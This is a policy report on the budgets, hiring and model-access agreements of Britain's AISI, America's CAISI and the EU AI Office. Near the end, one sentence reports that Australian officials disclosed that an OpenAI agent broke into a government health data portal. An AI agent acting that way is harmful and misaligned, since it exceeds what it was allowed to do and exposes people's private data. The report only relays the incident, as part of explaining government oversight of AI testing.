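| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | $89 million | |
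| AISI, 2026/27 | £60 million | $81 million | Excludes the October 2026 increase |
| AISI, from 2027/28 | £100 million | $134 million | Assumes an even spread of the £120 million over three years |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | | A starting sum, not comparable year by year |

Although $15 million better describes what CAISI could spend in 2026, the office can count on closer to $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Congress gave it $10 million in each of three fiscal years, even as the administration added to its tasks.

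### What a fully equipped CAISI would cost

The most detailed estimate of CAISI's funding needs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI. It concluded that doing all the tasks in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan would take at least $84 million a year. A limited CAISI that could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards would need $26 million.

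IFP's calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other running costs, a ratio it took from NIST's budget, and arrives at about $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10% for other overhead. Contracts and grants come to 10% of that larger sum, and computing to 8%:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000 per employee per year

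On that basis, $10 million pays for about 22 people, $15 million for 33 and $84 million for 185. These numbers include managers and support staff, because IFP uses the same cost for everyone. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so an office of 22 would have 19 or 20 technical staff for its work on biology, cyberattacks, foreign models and standards.

The administration's own request provides an independent check on IFP's figure. The administration asked for $16.053 million to expand CAISI in 2027 and for 34 new posts in NIST's AI work. That is about $472,000 per post, 4% above IFP's figure.

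IFP's total is harder to reproduce. Its four groups of tasks cost $3.5 million, $24.6 million, $13.7 million and $10.2 million, which add up to $52 million. If these sums cover only technical and policy staff, adding support staff at IFP's ratio and then applying its percentages gives $74 million to $79 million. Leadership posts may explain the remaining $5 million to $10 million. IFP lists its headcounts in an accompanying spreadsheet. The gap does not change the finding that CAISI has a small fraction of the funding its tasks require.

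IFP also makes a less reliable comparison, estimating that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. British public spending is roughly £1.35 trillion and American federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so the equivalent of AISI's £66 million is about $350 million.

The weakest assumption in the cost model is that computing takes 8 percent of spending, which comes to about $31,000 per employee, or $5.7 million a year for an office of 185. Companies may give testers free use of their models, but CAISI also examines Chinese and openly released models that it may have to run itself. Testing AI agents on long tasks is expensive because testers run each task many times and, as IFP acknowledges, try different setups to find out what a model can do at its best.

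British spending suggests that the non-staff share could be much larger. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is getting £100 million from the government, although the lab will use AI to detect biological threats, not to test models. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its money, so AISI spends considerably more per person. Some of AISI's money goes to outside research grants instead of computing, and CAISI uses NIST's buildings and services, so the comparison can only suggest that IFP's non-staff shares are low.

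The table below keeps the rest of IFP's method and changes only the share for computing.

| Computing, as a share of staff and overhead costs | Cost per employee | Staff on $10 million | Staff on $27 million | Staff on $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (IFP) | $454,000 | 22 | 59 | 185 |
| 25% | $520,000 | 19 | 52 | 162 |
| 50% | $616,000 | 16 | 44 | 136 |

Even if computing took up 50% of the budget, $84 million would pay for a staff several times larger than CAISI's present budget can support. At that share, an office with 185 people would need about $114 million, close to what some members of Congress have proposed.

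### The 2027 request and Congress's response

The administration's request for fiscal 2027, published in April 2026, would raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper by House Science Committee staff for a July hearing, divides the increase into about $11 million for testing American and foreign systems and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. In June, however, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

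The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. About $663 million of the drop comes from one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026, but the request also cuts ongoing work. Biotechnology measurement, for example, would lose $19 million, leaving $38 million. CAISI would therefore grow while NIST, its parent agency, shrinks, even though CAISI relies on NIST's scientists and services for part of its work.

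On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill that would restore about a quarter of the money the request would take from NIST. The committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, puts NIST at $1.1 billion, still roughly $750 million below its 2026 level. The summary has no separate figure for CAISI, and both chambers still had to agree on the bill. Any stopgap at the 2026 rate before then would leave CAISI with about $10 million, because the loan period ended in September.

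The House bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year, less than the president requested. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that the office would probably need nearer $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that it could use more resources. Obernolte had proposed a $100 million amendment in committee but withdrew it, saying it was impossible to know yet exactly what CAISI would need. The panel's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. According to Transformer, the bill's figure is lower because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets, which was $20 million.

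Support for more money is broad. Safety groups, universities and a software industry association signed a letter, published by ARI (2026) in April, asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. This support has not yet changed CAISI's $10 million. CAISI competes under a spending ceiling with every other programme in the same bill, including the census and NASA, and general approval does not help appropriators decide which of them to cut.

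### Loans, other agencies' money and a foundation

CAISI's supporters have looked for money outside the yearly appropriation, and CAISI has already tried one such source, a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The loan raised CAISI's budget by half in 2026 without a new vote in Congress. But the fund lent the money mainly for tools and methods to assess dangerous capabilities, a narrower purpose than CAISI's present tasks, and agencies normally repay the fund out of later budgets. A loan suits a one-off purchase such as test software. If CAISI used it for salaries, it would need another source of money for them when the loan ran out.

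The Commerce Department also has a fund for non-recurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which IFP suggests using for a similar burst of spending. NIST could instead move money from its laboratory account. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of this account, which would make it the largest source available without new legislation. However, limits on reprogramming would constrain any large shift, which would also take money from other NIST scientists.

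Other agencies can buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, a 1932 law that allows one federal body to pay another for work. A payment from the Department of Energy or the Pentagon would show that the agency values the results. It would also let that agency choose what CAISI tests, and risks that no agency has a budget for would tend to go untested. IFP regards such payments as piecemeal and insufficient even for a limited CAISI.

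A more lasting proposal is a NIST foundation, a nonprofit that could accept gifts from companies and philanthropists. The EPIC Act, introduced in two successive Congresses, would create one. IFP sees the foundation as a way to pay for fellowships and partnerships, while appropriations would still cover the core work.

The main objection to a NIST foundation is that its likeliest donors include the companies CAISI tests. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main funder of medical research, had this problem with its own foundation. In 2018 it ended a $100 million trial of moderate drinking that alcohol companies were mostly paying for through the foundation. An inquiry had found that NIH staff courted the companies and that the trial's design favoured a finding of health benefits. Legislators could bar frontier AI companies from giving to a NIST foundation, or limit their gifts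 to training and fellowships, but the foundation would then raise less. Britain's biosecurity lab raises a similar question, since two companies whose models AISI tests are providing much of the lab's resources in kind.

### Fees on industry

Many regulators charge the companies they supervise. In the United States, federal law sends the money agencies collect to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep it, which it often does. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill for 2027 would let the International Trade Administration, which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, keep $12 million in fees. Similar wording would let CAISI keep fees too, if it had authority to charge them.

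The best-studied example of a regulator partly funded by industry fees is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines for its reviews. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA negotiates the goals with industry. The fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's human drugs programme.

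The fees sped up drug approvals, as Congress intended. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drug applications fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.10% in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% in the eight years after. But the law also required the FDA to keep spending a minimum amount of its ordinary budget on drug reviews, and the auditors found that other activities lost staff and money as a result.

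Researchers disagree about what the deadlines did to safety. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner and lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs. Both findings can be true, since a system can help patients overall and still produce worse decisions when a deadline is close.

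The FDA's experience with deadlines matters most for AI. Companies releasing a new model every few months would want quick tests in return for their fees, and an office that depended on those fees would find it hard to ask for more time. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, but only a handful build frontier models, so one company's refusal or departure could leave an AI office short of money. Drug companies also pay because they cannot sell a medicine without approval. CAISI and AISI have no power to approve models, and a company that disliked a fee for voluntary testing could stop taking part.

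A compulsory levy would avoid some of these problems, particularly if the law set its size and kept it separate from any individual test. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission already charges the largest online platforms, including social media, a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on what they owed because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the error. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for makers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office would need new legislation before it could charge one.

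## Hiring and keeping technical staff

A government can raise an office's budget quickly, but the office may need a year or more to hire staff with the money. Britain's Incubator for AI, a unit that builds AI tools for the civil service, had £12 million to spend in the year to March 2025 and spent £5 million. DSIT blamed the underspend mainly on "delays in recruitment" in response to a freedom of information request, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report.

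The Incubator had 46 staff in June 2025, compared with the 70 that Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, had promised 16 months earlier. Recently advertised posts had drawn nearly 250 applications, so it did not lack applicants. At the unit's average salary of £67,300, another 24 people would have earned about £1.6 million, less than a quarter of the £7 million left over. Much of the rest was probably money for computing, contracts and projects that a full team would have run. DSIT told reporters that it did not recognise the "claims about hiring issues", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier answer.

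The Incubator does not test frontier models, but it belonged to the same department as AISI and wanted similar engineers. AISI grew much faster, partly because it had negotiated different hiring rules.

### From application to first day

Public hiring is slow partly by design. Open competition makes it harder for ministers and managers to give jobs to friends or political allies, and published criteria let a rejected candidate challenge the decision. In Britain the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires officials to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition.

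The AI Security Institute (AISI) still fills some posts this way, such as the research leadership job advertised in *Workstream Lead- AISI- L6*. AISI sets the grade, which fixes the pay range, and publishes the criteria. Recruiters score each CV against them. Candidates who pass give a panel a 30- to 45-minute presentation and answer questions. The successful candidate then goes through criminal record and security checks, and someone new to the civil service normally starts at the bottom of the pay band. Good candidates who miss out can stay on a reserve list for 12 months, so AISI can offer them a later vacancy without repeating the process.

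In the usual American process, personnel staff score and rank the applicants, military veterans get preference, and the manager chooses from the top-ranked applicants. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a post for an AI research scientist at CAISI from 4 to 29 December 2025, so the application window alone lasted 25 days. Personnel staff would read only the first two pages of a résumé, which is awkward for researchers with long publication lists.

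The EU recruits its permanent officials through competitions open to the whole Union. A competition for 240 AI specialists closed on 13 October 2026, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* (in Greek). Applicants take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test in their field and a written test. Those who pass join a reserve list from which EU institutions can hire, but they are not guaranteed a job. The European Court of Auditors found in 2020 that these competitions took more than a year on average to produce a list.

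The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that people in the field AISI was recruiting from normally start work one week after applying. The US Office of Personnel Management put the average federal hire at about 100 days in 2023. The one-week figure was used to argue for looser rules, and many companies hold several rounds of interviews, so it may describe the quickest hires better than typical ones. Even if companies took a month, a good candidate could have started elsewhere before a public panel had finished reading CVs.

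### Class approvals in Britain

The 2010 Act lets the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 and argued that it had to start work quickly and needed technical skills it could not find elsewhere in government. The two bodies then piloted "class approvals", in which the Commission approves a type of appointment in advance and AISI can make a limited number of such appointments without a full open competition.

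The Commission set conditions on the kinds of role and on how AISI fills them, including a requirement for several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports to the Commission, which checks that it meets these conditions. After the pilot, the Commission allowed DSIT to make more exceptions and extended the method to other organisations.

Publication is another safeguard, but it covers only the exceptions the Commission approves at Pay Band 2 (roughly director level) and above. The highest base salary on AISI's technical pay scale, £74,605, is for a grade below the senior civil service. Most AISI researchers would therefore probably not appear in the published list, and outsiders have to trust the Commission's monitoring.

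Class approvals also let a team skip open competition, so it may keep hiring from its own circle without meaning to, and interviews cannot remove that risk. Few people have worked on frontier AI safety, many of them know one another, and a good number have worked for the companies AISI tests. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, argued the opposing case in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, saying that removing names from applications and using standardised panels can make it harder to recognise rare technical talent. A researcher's reputation often rests on published work, and a panel that cannot see who wrote it loses some of the best evidence about the candidate.

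The Commission did not report how long AISI's hires now take, so it is unclear how close AISI has come to one week. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job notice with an August 2026 deadline, lists a screening interview, a take-home test, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders. These stages would be hard to fit into a week even before security vetting, whether or not the job came under a class approval.

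### AISI's pay allowance

AISI also needed a way to pay more than the civil service normally allows, so it keeps many technical posts outside the government's standard pay framework for digital specialists and adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. The table shows the pay scale from the August 2026 notice, with the employer's pension contribution calculated at the advertised 28.97% of base salary.

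| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

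The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the salary. AISI pays pension contributions only on the base, so someone at level 7 gets about £20,000 a year less in contributions than if AISI paid them on the full £145,000 salary. Moving from level 6 to level 7 raises the allowance but not the base.

This arrangement lets AISI raise pay without changing the grades that the rest of the civil service uses. However, Wallich also complained that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and an allowance does not help good researchers get promoted faster.

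### The American pay ceiling and the ways around it

Most American federal employees are on the General Schedule, a national pay scale of 15 grades with extra pay for expensive cities. The law caps pay on this scale at the salary of a senior political appointee, which was $195,200 in 2025. In Washington and San Francisco, where CAISI has its offices, experienced staff in the top grade reach that limit. NIST has its own system with broader pay bands, but the same limit applied to a research scientist job at CAISI, which was advertised at $120,579 to $195,200.

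AISI's top salary of £145,000 is about $194,000 at the exchange rate used earlier for its budget, almost the same as CAISI's. CAISI's advertised minimum is well above AISI's lowest technical salary of about $87,000, though AISI's figure covers more junior staff. Pay scales therefore cannot explain why AISI has so many more staff. Both offices pay considerably less than the industry. OpenAI's software engineers start at about $238,000, according to salary data that Fudzilla cites.

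CAISI can bypass the ordinary hiring rules in several ways, most of which speed up hiring without raising pay. NIST recruited for CAISI's security testing team under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Personnel staff check that applicants meet the minimum qualifications and forward everyone who does, without ranking them or giving preference to veterans. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience, which a degree could not replace. NIST recruited people to assess frontier models on the same terms. CAISI could extend these appointments to four years without another competition.

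Excepted-service appointments fall outside the normal competitive hiring system, and Congress or the personnel office can allow them for particular jobs. They give an agency more freedom over whom it hires and how, but the agency needs separate authority to offer higher pay. One law lets agencies pay up to a cabinet secretary's salary, about $250,000 in 2025, for a small number of critical posts if the White House budget office and the personnel office approve.

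Federal agencies can get around the pay ceiling by borrowing staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university, state government or qualifying non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four. The employee can stay on the lender's payroll, and the two organisations agree on who pays. AI companies cannot lend staff this way, and federal law makes it a crime for a private employer to top up a federal employee's salary in return for government work. This arrangement therefore suits professors and researchers at non-profits better than engineers from OpenAI or Google.

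CAISI also takes people who are not federal employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to join as guest researchers or through federal hiring. The terms for non-employees can be modest. For example, another AI group at NIST offered an associate $80,000 for a year, with options to renew.

### Staff cuts, a hiring freeze and closed vacancies

President Trump froze civilian hiring across the federal government on 20 January 2025 and kept the freeze until mid-October, with some exemptions. In February his administration began dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits with weaker job protection. Many staff at CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, were probationary because the institute was only about a year old. News outlets reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss around 500 people, including some at the institute,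 but it dismissed far fewer soon afterwards. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also left in February.

No public count exists of how many others left because of the cuts. The hiring freeze probably did more lasting harm than the cuts, because it stopped most recruitment for almost nine months at an office that needed to grow. The government shutdown then lasted until 12 November, and CAISI's research scientist job notice appeared about three weeks later.

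CAISI's next period of recruitment was short. In March, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) described the office as expanding to carry out 17 tasks from the White House's AI plan. By 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST gave no reason. Money is a plausible explanation, because the page was dated the last day of the fiscal year, when the technology loan that had supplemented CAISI's budget also ran out.

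These jobs have also become less secure. NIST warns recruits in its job notices that they may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the agency will end their employment unless it certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. An executive order of April 2025 introduced this rule across the government. Previously, employees who finished probation stayed unless a manager acted to remove them. Now someone who leaves a company for CAISI not only accepts lower pay but can also lose the job because a manager failed to act.

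### Contracts, delays and empty posts in Brussels

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and wanted another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recent job adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, thought the pay was good by the standards of almost any other sector but uncompetitive for AI experts.

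The Commission filled many technical jobs with contract staff, including 27 "technology specialists" it recruited in two rounds in 2024. Contracts let it hire for a particular skill without a Union-wide competition, but hiring still took several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety and helps fund Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. These contracts also usually have a maximum length, so the Office can lose people just as they have learned how to supervise a company.

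Leadership posts stayed empty longer. The unit that oversees the riskiest models, known as A3, had no permanent head for around 18 months, from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran it herself. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (in Croatian), relaying Politico, reports that the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in January 2026. He is a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience who previously worked on telecommunications and technology funding, not AI safety. His knowledge of the Commission's procedures may suit a unit about to use new legal powers. Simon Möller, who came from Google, leads the unit's AI safety work.

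Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. By late July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, apparently the same role. Despite these vacancies, Unit A3 published its code of practice for makers of general-purpose models in July 2025, while Sioli was still standing in.

The 2026 recruitment was small, and reports differ on when the new staff would start. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two units that carry out the AI Act, and expected about 40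 of them to become available during 2027. Those units had 71 staff when the powers took effect. Another 40 would bring them to just over half of the 200 that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for in 2024.

The competition for AI specialists that closed in October 2026 could eventually help with pay and job security. The advertised salary starts at €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year (roughly $126,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used), which is above the top of the range in the 2025 adverts. But the competition recruits for EU institutions generally, and successful candidates will probably not start work before 2027.

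### Nationality and security clearance

CAISI hires only American citizens. The rule protects sensitive government work, but it excludes many people who build AI in the United States. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022 fewer than 40% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees there. Some of the others have since become citizens, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how many CAISI cannot hire.

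The EU AI Office normally hires only EU citizens, though EU staff rules allow exceptions. Transformer found that this requirement and political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities were shrinking the pool of candidates and slowing decisions. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, added that many European experts had moved to the United States for higher pay or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Since Brexit, the requirement has also generally excluded British citizens, though London is one of Europe's main centres of AI research.

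AISI's nationality rules differ by post. The workstream lead post was open to British, Irish and some Commonwealth, European and Turkish nationals, and DSIT would not sponsor visas. This excluded Americans without another eligible nationality, although most leading AI companies are American. AISI advertises that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many other technical roles. One legal basis for such appointments is the Aliens' Employment Act 1955, under which a minister can certify that a foreign candidate has exceptional qualifications.

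Security clearance further narrows the pool of candidates. Both AISI notices require Security Check clearance, the level that gives regular access to secret material, and applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. A researcher moving from California could meet the nationality rules but still struggle to get clearance. Wallich said that lengthy and restrictive vetting can stop experts without a long history in Britain from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

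The government has good reason to be cautious, because these staff see companies' unreleased models and sensitive work on weapons. Offices can reduce the conflict by splitting the work, so that recruits without clearance study safeguards or publish research while cleared colleagues handle secret evidence. AISI's willingness to hire widely suggests that some of its work allows this. But the person who best understands a model may then be unable to attend the meeting where officials discuss what it could do.

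### How many people the offices have

The offices count staff in different ways, and technical staff are usually a minority of the total.

| Office | Total staff | Technical staff | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 250 in August 2025 | About 90 in August 2025; later more than 100 | The total includes policy, strategy and operations staff |
| CAISI | Probably no more than about 80 in July 2026 | No public figure | An estimate from a comparison with AISI |
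| EU AI Office | More than 125 in autumn 2025 | 36 or 37 in unit A3 in July 2026 | A3 is the nearest equivalent to a testing team, but not everyone in it is technical |

AISI's later figure is its own. The CAISI estimate is based on a July 2026 report in Transformer that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. Dividing AISI's 250 by three gives a maximum of about 83. Based on IFP's estimate of the cost per employee, CAISI's 2026 budget would cover closer to 33, so the real number was probably well below the maximum, unless other parts of NIST or outside institutions were paying many of its people. For the EU, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for unit A3, and tportal gives 37. The other AI Act unit, for regulation and compliance, therefore has about 34.

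AISI's budget in 2025/26 was about £264,000 per employee, including computing and research grants. At that ratio, the extra £120 million from its October 2026 increase would support about 150 more people if it comes to £40 million a year. AISI took about 21 months to reach 250 staff, including some it inherited from the taskforce, so hiring another 150 at the same pace would take more than a year, and longer if many people leave.

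### Why people join and why they leave

AISI promises recruits several things that a company or university may not offer, including access to unreleased models from more than one developer, plenty of computing power, chances to publish and a direct line to ministers. It also advertises research "without product pressure". Some people with good alternatives have accepted the offer. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI, and Jade Leung, who also joined, had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Each of them could presumably have earned more in industry.

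Such cases show that some experts will accept less money, but not how many refused. A researcher who has already earned a lot at a technology company can afford a public salary more easily than a recent graduate with debts. An office that relies on enthusiasm for its mission may therefore have more success with senior scientists than with the engineers who build and run its tests.

The job's appeal also depends partly on decisions outside the office's control. When the White House asked companies in September to keep new models from AISI, the institute briefly lost access to those models as one of its best arguments to recruits. The halt to CAISI's public assessments makes the job less attractive to scientists who need publications to find their next one.

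Staff leave for other government offices as well as for companies. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the EU AI Office, and at least two people made the opposite move in 2025. These moves spread experience between governments, but a small unit may need months to replace one specialist. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had also lost staff, apart from the three senior officials who were due to move to the White House.

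Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should be able to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Under such a system, specialists join the government for a few years and are expected to return to industry or research afterwards. AI changes quickly, so new staff bring current knowledge, and more people will accept a pay cut for two years than for a career. Britain also uses exceptions to open competition to bring in specialists for a fixed period.

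Short stays are a particular problem in evaluation work, where someone has to maintain the test software, remember why an earlier result was misleading and keep up relationships with companies. Staff who expect to return to an AI company may also hesitate to criticise one. A permanent core of engineers and managers could preserve the office's knowledge while visiting researchers come and go, but CAISI's small budget makes it hard to fund both. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy organisation, told Politico that the Commission should offer secure contracts, competitive pay and direct lines of communication to attract and keep people who can supervise the most advanced companies.

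### Signs that hiring is failing

A large underspend is the easiest sign of hiring trouble to find, because departments publish accounts or must answer requests for them. It matters more when an office has plenty of applicants, as the Incubator did, because it then suggests slow or unsuitable selection rather than a lack of interest. An office can spend its whole budget and still be short of specialists if it hires contractors or fills posts that are easier to recruit for, so the number of technical staff is a better measure than total headcount.

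Announcements of new posts can overstate how many people are at work. The EU announced 38 extra staff to help with enforcement, but the Commission expected the jobs to become available over the following year. Long vacancies in top posts are also a warning sign, particularly when the person filling in has another full-time job, as Sioli did in Brussels.

A closed careers page may only mean that an office is fully staffed. CAISI's is more worrying because the office had 17 tasks, had recently lost staff and had a request for more before Congress. The most useful figures would be the time from a job's closing date to the recruit's first day, the share of offers accepted and the number of specialists who leave within two years. AISI would be a good office to publish them first, since other British departments are now copying its hiring methods.

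## Getting access to models and testing them before release

Once an office has hired specialists, it needs models for them to test. AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements that companies can leave, while the European Commission can require access.

### From promises to agreements

At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading AI companies supported government testing of their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given AISI pre-release access. The companies had endorsed testing without settling which models they would share, when, or on what terms.

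In August 2024 the American office signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each gave the office access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so the office could not sue a company that withheld a model.

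The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together and ran their first joint pre-release tests that autumn. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. In the American part of the o1 tests, the model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

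The Trump administration kept and renegotiated the agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section about the three new agreements from its website, Transformer reported. NIST had announced the agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders know their general scope but cannot check what each company promised.

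Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both were statements of intent that covered security research and the use of AI in public services and the economy. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested both companies' models in 2024, so the memoranda mostly described an existing working relationship. AISI has since signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

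### What companies and governments give each other

The company mainly contributes a version of its model that the public never gets. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and AISI can switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. With them on, testers would learn how well the classifiers worked but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

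In return, the government offers its secret knowledge, such as which steps in building a weapon are hardest. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security. IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments that have weapons experts, such as Energy and Homeland Security.

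Companies also get a single office to deal with, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. They get free help finding flaws before criminals do, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the product. That claim is awkward for the testers, because customers may mistake a test for an approval.

Companies want to keep their models from leaking and their methods from reaching rivals. Agencies also want to keep their test questions from helping attackers or ending up in the next model's training data. AISI's published results reflect these concerns, giving success rates and general descriptions but little that an attacker could copy.

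The company decides how much to show evaluators. In their published tests, AISI and CAISI mostly give a model tasks and record what it does, which does not require seeing how the company trained it. Private evaluators can see more. OpenAI has promised four of them access to source code and training data, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### The models AISI did not get

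A company can also withhold a whole model. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still saw models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

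Anthropic appears to have been following the White House's request to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It became public on 24 September, a day after Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested several American models before release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American agencies had already finished reviewing each one.

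British officials played down the effect of the ban, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed its decision by 11 October. AISI's good relations with Anthropic could not protect it from the ban, because the company also had to deal with its own government.

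### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The United States tried to make testing more systematic with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The Department of War acted through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and Homeland Security acted through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

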